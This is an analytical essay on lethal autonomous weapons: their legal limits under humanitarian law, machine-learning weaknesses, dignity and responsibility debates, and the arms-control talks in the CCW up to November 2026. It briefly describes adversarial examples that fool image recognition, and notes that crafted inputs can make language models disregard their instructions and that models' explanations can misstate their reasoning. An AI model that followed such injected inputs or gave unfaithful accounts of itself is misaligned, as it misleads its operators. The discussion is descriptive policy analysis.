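An attack on a military target is lawful only if the harm to civilians is not excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Judging this means weighing things that have no common unit, such as a tank and a number of lives. The military value of a target also changes during a war. Destroying the enemy's communications can be decisive at the start but disastrous when both sides are about to negotiate.

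The US military already uses a program called Bugsplat to choose and direct munitions so that they cause as little collateral damage as possible. Sharkey calls this the "easy" proportionality problem. The "hard" problem is deciding whether the expected damage is acceptable at all. Grünwald and Kehl doubt that software could do this reliably, because it takes so much knowledge of the world and of people. Dederer is more open to the possibility. The legal test is what a reasonable, well-informed person would have expected, so he thinks the law does not require a subjective judgement that only a human could make.

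Dederer illustrates the difficulty with a German case. On 4 September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein ordered an air strike in Afghanistan on two fuel tankers hijacked by the Taliban and stuck on a sandbank. Estimates of the dead range from just over ten to just over a hundred. A machine in Klein's place would have needed to know the security situation in the region and judge whether the people collecting fuel were taking part in hostilities, how dangerous the tankers were as potential bombs, and whether a low pass could have warned people away. Klein had several hours, technical reconnaissance and an informant and still ordered the strike, so the case is weaker evidence for human judgement than it might seem. Federal prosecutors closed their investigation of him in 2010.

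Precaution requires an attacker to choose the means that will harm civilians least and to warn them where possible. Grünwald and Kehl think autonomous weapons could come closer to satisfying this principle than the other two, because it resembles the easy proportionality problem. But they call this point rather theoretical, because circumstances can change at any moment between planning and firing. A person or system therefore has to assess all three principles together immediately before the attack and be able to call it off.

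One possible solution is "boxed autonomy", in which a commander makes the legal assessment in advance for a limited area and period, and the weapon acts alone only within those limits. This could work on the high seas or deep under water, where civilians are unlikely to be present. The German air-defence system MANTIS already fits this description in its automatic mode, with a box about 20 km in radius. It remains unclear how large a box may be, and what happens if civilians enter it or the target surrenders. Boxes also work worst in confusing places that are dangerous for soldiers, where armies have the most reason to send machines.

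### The technical limits

Much of this doubt comes from how machine learning works. A system needs many good examples to learn from. By 2018 the self-driving car company Waymo had collected data from more than 16 million km on public roads, which helps its cars cope with rare events. Grünwald and Kehl saw no clear way to collect comparable data for battlefields, where conditions change quickly and an enemy interferes. A weapon developed for open country might also fail in a city.

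Image recognition can fail in ways that no person would. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues slightly altered pictures that a program had classified correctly. People could hardly see the difference, but the program labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Changing a single pixel can be enough to fool a program, and small stickers can make software misread a stop sign. An enemy has good reason to look for such tricks, so a weapon's accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to how it will perform in combat.

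The outputs are also opaque. A program may give an image a score of 0.93 for the category "cat", and even its developer cannot trace the reasons. This would make it hard to find and correct the fault after a wrongful attack.

Armed forces usually certify equipment by testing it in every circumstance they can think of. This is hardly possible for a weapon meant to handle unforeseen events, and Grünwald and Kehl found no accepted alternative. Simulations can help, but only to the extent that they resemble the conditions of war.

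A system that keeps learning in use is harder still to certify, because its behaviour moves away from the behaviour that was tested. A German ethics commission on automated driving concluded in 2017 that such systems should not control safety-critical functions until they can reliably assess situations and meet safety requirements. Grünwald and Kehl apply this to weapons, arguing that systems that keep learning should not control firing, which is plainly safety-critical. An Article 36 review would also mean little if the weapon could change afterwards. Dederer would not exclude learning systems outright, but would require constant observation, the ability to switch the weapon off, and a new review after any substantial change.

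These problems can remain even when a person is in charge. The supervisor of a highly automated system has almost nothing to do until something goes wrong, and then has to understand it immediately. In 2003, the Patriot air-defence system wrongly shot down a British and a US Navy aircraft in Iraq.

### How the account of AI has aged

Parts of this account are now out of date. Grünwald and Kehl wrote that machines could not follow a conversation and understand in the abstract what it was about. Large language models now do this routinely. Grünwald and Kehl also classed every existing application as "narrow" AI, and noted that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, had to learn each game from scratch. A single general-purpose model can now write software, translate texts and interpret photographs.

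This weakens the argument about context. Given a photograph of the drifting warship, a current model could probably point out the smoke and explain why the ship might be out of the fight. Software may therefore not need human-like intelligence to take such things into account. But a lawful weapon would have to get this right consistently, within seconds, from poor images and against an enemy trying to fool it. The most capable models also run in data centres, which a drone cannot reach once the enemy has jammed its link.

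The other limits have changed less. Researchers still have no general defence against adversarial examples, and carefully worded inputs can similarly get language models to disregard their instructions. Models now produce fluent explanations of their answers, but these do not always match how the model reached the answer. There is still no accepted way to certify that a weapon based on machine learning will operate lawfully in surroundings where it has not been tested. The shortage of data has eased the most, because the war in Ukraine has produced huge amounts of drone video, though this covers only one war.

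In 2015, two Dutch advisory bodies expected that people would have to assess distinction, proportionality and precaution for at least another ten years. That period has passed, and no weapon is publicly known to make all three assessments reliably by itself.

### Human dignity

Many ethicists would object to letting an autonomous weapon kill people even if it never broke the law. Their argument goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat a person merely as a means. Germany's constitution makes human dignity inviolable. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the state therefore may not shoot down a hijacked aircraft with innocent passengers aboard, even to save others, because this would treat the passengers as objects.

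Grünwald and Kehl acknowledge that war is different, since the law permits killing in it. But they derive a minimum requirement that whoever kills a person should at least recognise that the victim is a person. A machine can classify a shape as "human" without understanding what being human means, and it can't feel mercy. On this view, its victims are merely objects in a calculation. The argument covers only attacks on people, so it is not an objection to a weapon that shoots down drones.

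The philosophers Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves reply that long-range weapons and weapons of mass destruction involve no mutual recognition either, so if its absence violates dignity, most of modern warfare does too. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher thinks that whether a weapon violates dignity depends on how an army uses it and what this does to the victims, for instance if they live in constant fear. He grants that autonomous weapons may be especially likely to have such effects, but says hidden landmines and remotely piloted drones can have them too.

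Dederer replies on legal grounds that soldiers may kill enemy combatants because of their status, without judging them morally as individuals. Dederer argues that the German constitution allows the country to fight wars under these rules, so its guarantee of dignity cannot demand such a judgement for each death. International human rights treaties may not help much either. Annika Rauch (2020), in *Autonome Waffensysteme und Völkerrecht*, points out that they bind a state abroad only where it exercises jurisdiction, which courts often take to mean effective control. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights found no such control in a case of aerial bombing. Rauch thinks that whether the treaties apply to autonomous weapons depends on the circumstances of each use.

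Jenkins and Purves's comparison is hard to answer, though it does not fully refute the argument. An artillery officer may never see the people he kills, but he can know that he is killing people and can refuse to do it. Grünwald and Kehl find it plausible that killing by machine is degrading, but concede that this view will persuade only people who share the underlying intuitions.

### Who is responsible

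A weapon cannot be held legally responsible, so responsibility has to fall on a person or a state. A state is responsible for what members of its armed forces do. Grünwald and Kehl argue that this covers what autonomous weapons do, because a person switches them on, but they note that the point is disputed. Dederer sees a difficulty when a state has reviewed a weapon properly and a commander uses it exactly as intended, but it does something unforeseeable and kills civilians. Nobody has broken a rule in that case, so there is no unlawful conduct for which the state could be held responsible.

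Criminal law leaves a similar gap. A commander is guilty only if he knew the weapon would commit a war crime or was at least negligent. Vöneky points out that he would have given only a general order to deploy it, so prosecutors could hardly prove that he intended the particular attack. Victims could sue the manufacturer, but they would have to prove that the violation was caused by a defect in a complex machine whose workings are secret.

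Grünwald and Kehl see this as a shortcoming of existing law that states could fix. They suggest strict liability, or liability without fault. German law already imposes it on animal owners, and a 1972 convention imposes it for damage that space objects cause on the ground. Tamper-proof records of the weapon's actions could help investigators.

Vöneky calls the hope for strict liability completely unrealistic. She does not expect states that want these weapons to accept it, whether by treaty or voluntarily, and says that holding a commander liable without fault would contradict the basic principles of state liability. She also objects that the report treats responsibility mainly as an ethical question, when it is a legal one. Her prediction about states is convincing. Even if they did accept strict liability, it would mainly secure compensation for victims and would not lead to convictions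 for war crimes.

The moral gap is wider, because it exists even when the killing is legal. A statute can make someone liable for harm that was not their fault, but not morally guilty of it. Sparrow fears that deaths would come to resemble accidents or natural events, with nobody having to justify them to their own conscience. The philosopher Alexander Leveringhaus wants a person always to be able to decide against killing.

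Müller denies that a responsibility gap rules out autonomous weapons, and Birnbacher does not find it a compelling objection either. Koch and Rinke, in their ethics study for TAB, would instead ask whether anyone may start a process in which the link between a person's action and the weapon's effects has become arbitrary. This puts the responsibility back on the people who launch the weapon and those who order them to, because they chose to give up control, even if they did not choose the victim.

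### Doubts without a final verdict

Grünwald and Kehl conclude that the doubts about autonomous weapons clearly outweigh the arguments for them, mainly because the risks, from malfunctions to arms races, are incalculable and because Germany has a constitutional duty to protect human dignity. But they say that ethics cannot categorically approve or reject a technology as a licensing authority would, because every ethical judgement depends on premises that others may not share.

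They nevertheless recommend, as a precaution, that Germany neither develop nor use such weapons and work towards a ban. Because the German constitution protects dignity without exception, they consider the mere possibility of a violation reason enough to abstain. The argument is sound for Germany, but a government without such a constitution has less reason to accept it. They add that most of the ethical objections would disappear if people had adequate control over the choice of target and the attack, although nobody has settled what "adequate" means.

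The Red Cross has held a more definite position since May 2021. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and all those that target people. It would restrict the rest, for example by limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature, allowing their use only where there are no civilians, limiting the area and duration of use, and requiring a supervisor who can intervene in time. This is close to boxed autonomy and would still allow defences against incoming shells. Because the weapons could not target people, they would not need to recognise that a soldier is wounded, but they would still need to recognise when the crew of a disabled tank want to surrender.

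## The arms control options and what became of them

Limits on autonomous weapons would be easier to agree on before armies own the weapons. TAB calls setting such limits early "preventive arms control", which involves recognising a technology's dangers early, explaining them to the responsible politicians, and limiting them through national and international institutions. In 2020 TAB saw a "window of opportunity" for this that was closing as armies built autonomous functions into weapons of all kinds.

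States banned blinding laser weapons preventively in 1995, but Grünwald and Kehl report why some specialists doubt that states can repeat this with autonomous weapons. Robin Geiß observes that international law has usually regulated new weapons at least one war too late. Hitoshi Nasu and Robert McLaughlin argue that states are unlikely to ban a weapon before they understand what it can do, which means developing it almost to the point of use. If it then proves valuable, they will not want to give it up. Paul Scharre adds that successful bans have mostly covered weapons that were horrible but not very useful. Autonomous weapons are poor candidates by that measure, because armies badly want their speed and independence from radio links.

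The main forum is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, which had 125 member states when the report came out. It restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, with a separate protocol for each type. Autonomous weapons have been on its agenda since 2014. Grünwald and Kehl consider it well suited to the question of whether such weapons can comply with humanitarian law. The security risks, such as arms races and unintended escalation, had no suitable forum. This is a serious gap because two autonomous fleets could start a war on the high seas without hitting any civilians.

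### What existing treaties cover

No arms control treaty mentions autonomous weapons, but several would cover some of them. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) set ceilings for tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Its definitions do not mention a crew, apparently because negotiators feared that unmanned weapons might otherwise fall outside the limits, so an autonomous tank would have counted as a tank. New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, would have covered a nuclear-armed drone with enough range. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons prohibit any device designed to spread such agents, whether or not it has a pilot.

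These treaties limit vehicles or their payloads, so an army could make every permitted tank autonomous without violating them. They were also in decline. Russia stopped taking part in the CFE treaty in 2015, and the United States left the INF treaty on medium-range missiles in August 2019.

### Why inspectors cannot count autonomy

Inspectors under the CFE treaty could count the tanks in a depot, but a similar visit would reveal little about autonomy, because two drones that look identical may differ only in their software. Grünwald and Kehl see no workable way to inspect that software. Governments would be unlikely to show outsiders the code that controls their weapons, and even if they did, they could install a different version after the inspectors left. A cap on numbers would be difficult even before verification, because the parties would first have to agree which machines count, and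 many drones also have civilian uses.

Voluntary reporting is too unreliable to be a substitute. The UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which states report their arms imports and exports, has had a category for armed drones since 2016, but states' reports conflict even on tanks. For 2016, Germany reported exporting seven tanks to Singapore and one to Switzerland, but neither country reported receiving them. Spain reported importing 108 Leopard 2 tanks that do not appear among Germany's reported exports.

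Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann have proposed recording what a weapon does instead of inspecting its code. A tamper-proof black box would store encrypted data about each mission. If investigators had good reason to think an attack was illegal, they could examine the record of it without learning other military secrets. Grünwald and Kehl think this could help but would not be enough on its own, because the records would show how an army had used a weapon, and arms control also requires confidence about what states are developing and stockpiling.

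Grünwald and Kehl consider verification necessary for a ban or for limits on arsenals. That may be too strict, because the Biological Weapons Convention has never had a verification system. But the convention is not an encouraging example, since the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining it. Rules about use, such as keeping autonomous weapons out of towns, would be easier to monitor than rules about possession, because others can often see where an attack took place.

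### The camps in the CCW

In November 2018, 28 states, including Austria, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and Pakistan, wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of non-governmental organisations. Supporters argued that machines must never decide whether people live or die, that autonomous weapons are incompatible with humanitarian law, and that they would make governments more willing to use force. They also wanted an immediate moratorium, because the weapons might spread while diplomats were still negotiating. Grünwald and Kehl describe the group as smaller countries with the possible exception of China. That description doesn't fit Brazil or Pakistan, but most states with advanced arms industries were not in the group.

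China was listed as supporting a ban, but only on the use of autonomous weapons, not their development or production. Its definition also covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they were running, that killed regardless of the circumstances, and that could learn to exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban on these terms would restrict China very little.

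Britain and Russia thought existing law was enough. The British government argued that people already control a weapon at every stage, including political guidelines, research, legal review, deployment and the assessment of an attack, and that these controls could regulate any new technology. It firmly rejected a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Russia wanted each state to apply its own standards and doubted that anyone could define a minimum of meaningful human control. It also insisted that highly automated weapons already in service should not count as autonomous, arguing that their precision reduced the danger to civilians.

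The United States considered it too early to negotiate even a politically binding document. US diplomats argued that AI could protect civilians by making attacks more accurate, and that states should first study how. Like the British, they also relied on national weapons reviews. The argument for waiting was reasonable in 2018, when little was known about the weapons, but states can use it indefinitely because there will always be more to learn about a developing technology.

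Germany and France wanted to begin with softer measures.

### The Franco-German proposal

In November 2017, Germany and France proposed a political declaration that would not be legally binding. States would affirm that people will continue to make the final decision on using lethal force and keep sufficient control over lethal weapons, and that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. States could also voluntarily share information and good practice on weapons reviews, and invite observers to demonstrations of new systems. A politically binding code of conduct would follow, and a committee of technical experts would keep governments informed. The two governments reasoned that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet and that a ban could not win unanimous support.

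Many states welcomed the proposed declaration as a middle way. Campaigners and some delegations called it too weak, and Grünwald and Kehl largely agree that it only repeated the minimum on which states had already reached consensus. Its strength was that opponents of a treaty could tolerate it, and even Britain accepted it as a possible starting point.

States agreed on something close to the declaration before TAB published its report. Grünwald and Kehl reproduce ten "possible guiding principles" from 2018, including that humanitarian law applies to all weapons and that people cannot transfer accountability to machines. In November 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven principles, adding one on the interaction between humans and machines, but they did not go on to adopt the code of conduct.

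By 2022 Germany and France, together with other European states, had proposed a "two-tier" approach. States would rule out weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and would regulate other autonomous weapons. This goes further than the 2017 proposal, but it would ban only the extreme case.

### Staying in the CCW

Grünwald and Kehl advised Germany to remain active in the CCW whatever else it did. The militarily important states take part, and the talks keep the subject on the agenda and inform specialists even if they produce no agreement. But every decision requires consensus, so progress would probably be slow and limited to small steps, and the weapons might spread in the meantime. The report also noted that Germany, which had chaired the expert meetings of 2015 and 2016, had pressed its own position less forcefully because it was acting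 as a mediator and trying to find common ground.

The warning about consensus has proved accurate. In 2023 the CCW's members told their expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument. Since 2024 the group's Dutch chair has been developing a draft known as the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text. A year later more than 70 states had taken the same position, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign.

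The expert group agreed on a text on 5 September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes it as a definition of lethal autonomous weapons and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The Dutch foreign minister said 128 countries had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This is the closest states have come to a common definition, though the text is not binding.

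The CCW's review conference in Geneva had to consider whether to start negotiating a treaty. Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, gave the conference dates as 16 to 20 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). Midway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of such an instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That is far more than the 28 that supported a ban in 2018, but the figures are not directly comparable, because a binding instrument could regulate autonomous weapons without banning them all.

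Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its main provisions in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The majority then made repeated concessions to win over Russia and the United States, and the planned protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the verb and the prohibitions. By 3:30 a.m., both were gone, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

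Løvold supports a treaty and considers the outcome a failure. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and says the result leaves open whether future measures will be legally binding. Formally, states have made some progress since 2023, because they have now agreed to work on an instrument and not just its elements. But any state can still prevent the instrument from becoming binding or from being finished.

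### A treaty without the great powers

If the CCW proved too slow, Germany could help form a coalition of willing states, non-governmental organisations and international bodies. Grünwald and Kehl take as a model the Ottawa process, which produced the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines after CCW members had agreed only to restrict them. A coalition can move quickly because nobody has a veto, and others may join later. But China, Russia and the United States never joined the Ottawa treaty, although mines are of limited use to strong armies. Grünwald and Kehl conclude that a treaty on autonomous weapons would hardly help without the leading military powers, and suggest that less ambitious prohibitions might attract more of them.

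This conclusion is convincing for arms races, since a treaty cannot restrain rivals who stay outside it, but less convincing for the protection of civilians. Grünwald and Kehl themselves call the mine ban an undeniable humanitarian success, and the United States, though not a member, largely followed its main rules outside the Korean peninsula from 2014 until January 2020. A treaty can therefore influence outsiders, although President Trump was able to reverse the US policy without breaking any commitment.

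Since then the Ottawa treaty has also lost members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced their withdrawal in 2025 because of the threat from Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons could come under the same pressure if its members had a hostile neighbour that used such weapons.

The UN General Assembly offers another way around the veto, because it decides by majority. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. These led to a report by the Secretary-General and to consultations in New York in May 2025. In October 2026 support stood at 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The resolutions are not binding, and voting for one is much easier than giving up a weapon, but the votes show that a coalition would have many states to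 recruit from. After the conference in Geneva, Løvold argued that those serious about a treaty would now have to pursue it outside the CCW.

### New forums for the security risks

Neither the CCW nor an Ottawa-style treaty would necessarily deal with arms races and accidental escalation. Grünwald and Kehl therefore suggest a framework convention, with regular meetings and a small secretariat, that states could make stricter over time. For example, the 1985 convention on the ozone layer began as a fairly soft agreement and was strengthened by the Montreal Protocol. Governments could also set up a less formal dialogue. As examples, Grünwald and Kehl mention the Australia Group, in which 42 states and the European Commission coordinate to stop chemical and biological weapons from spreading, and a working party on new technologies at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

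Such forums are easier to organise than treaty negotiations and, unlike private initiatives, have democratic legitimacy. Grünwald and Kehl do not discuss the forums' drawbacks, but limited membership is an obvious one. Neither China nor Russia belongs to the OECD, so the organisation could hardly calm a race between China and the United States.

Governments have since created new forums, but these cover military AI in general. The Netherlands hosted the first of a series of international summits in February 2023, where the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. By the end of 2024, more than 50 states had endorsed it, including Germany but not China or Russia. In November 2024, the US and Chinese presidents affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This addresses one of the gravest risks, but it is only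 a statement and provides no way to check compliance.

Germany could also try to revive conventional arms control. Grünwald and Kehl described a successor to the CFE treaty that would explicitly include unmanned weapons and limit either their number or their capabilities. Such a treaty would reduce tensions in Europe even if nobody built an autonomous weapon. It would need reliable verification, and they considered it unlikely in the near future because of poor relations with Russia. In the meantime, states could disclose their stocks voluntarily, or an international observatory could monitor the spread of autonomous weapons.

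This option has fared worst. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and formally left the CFE treaty in 2023, after which NATO members suspended it. New START expired in February 2026.

### Export controls

Export rules could slow the spread of autonomous weapons without a new treaty. The Arms Trade Treaty sets standards for trade in the main types of conventional weapons and probably covers armed drones. The 41 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Their control lists already include some software, such as programs that analyse sensor data, so they could add critical software for autonomous weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers large drones, but China, Israel, Iran and Pakistan are not members.

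Export controls have considerable drawbacks. They discriminate against the countries they exclude, which can harm trade, provoke retaliation and encourage smuggling. They are also badly suited to software, which anyone can send abroad electronically and which AI researchers often publish anyway. Grünwald and Kehl therefore suggest monitoring exports first, and working out rules with companies and scientists so that civilian uses do not suffer.

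Some governments have instead loosened their export controls. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would apply less strict rules to drones flying slower than 800 km/h, after American drone makers had complained that the missile regime put them at a disadvantage against Chinese competitors. The war in Ukraine has exposed another weakness, since the small attack drones used there fall far below the payload and range at which the regime's strictest rules begin.

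### Germany acting alone

Germany could also make a binding, verifiable commitment on its own not to use, buy or develop autonomous weapons. Grünwald and Kehl see this as the consistent continuation of a position the government already held, and as a way to take the constitutional protection of human dignity seriously. Other states might follow, but the great powers might ignore it. Germany would first have to draw a credible line between permitted and prohibited uses of AI. It would also have to align its research funding and export policy with the commitment.

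The hardest part is drawing the line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. In 2018 the German government rejected only autonomous weapons that completely exclude people from decisions to use force against human beings. Grünwald and Kehl point out that this leaves room for weapons with even the slightest human supervision. The 2021 coalition agreement similarly rejected lethal autonomous weapons entirely beyond human control and promised to work for an international ban on them. No binding and verifiable renunciation is known to have followed, and the Bundeswehr has since begun to buy loitering munitions.

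The clearest legal limit comes from the European Union, which bars its defence fund from paying for lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control over strikes on people. Member states had drafted the rule when Grünwald and Kehl wrote, and it became law in 2021. The fund was to spend about 500 million euros a year on research and about a billion on development and procurement. The rule does not restrict what member states develop with their own money.

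For Germany itself, Grünwald and Kehl also recommended a broad public debate and a national guideline on the military use of autonomous weapons. They wanted a commission of ministries, researchers, campaigners and members of parliament to study the security risks, and they thought the national AI strategy should cover military applications.

There is no good evidence that the report changed German policy. Løvold does not mention it in his account of the negotiations. German policy agrees with TAB's advice on some points, such as working for a ban through the CCW, but the government already held those positions when the report came out.
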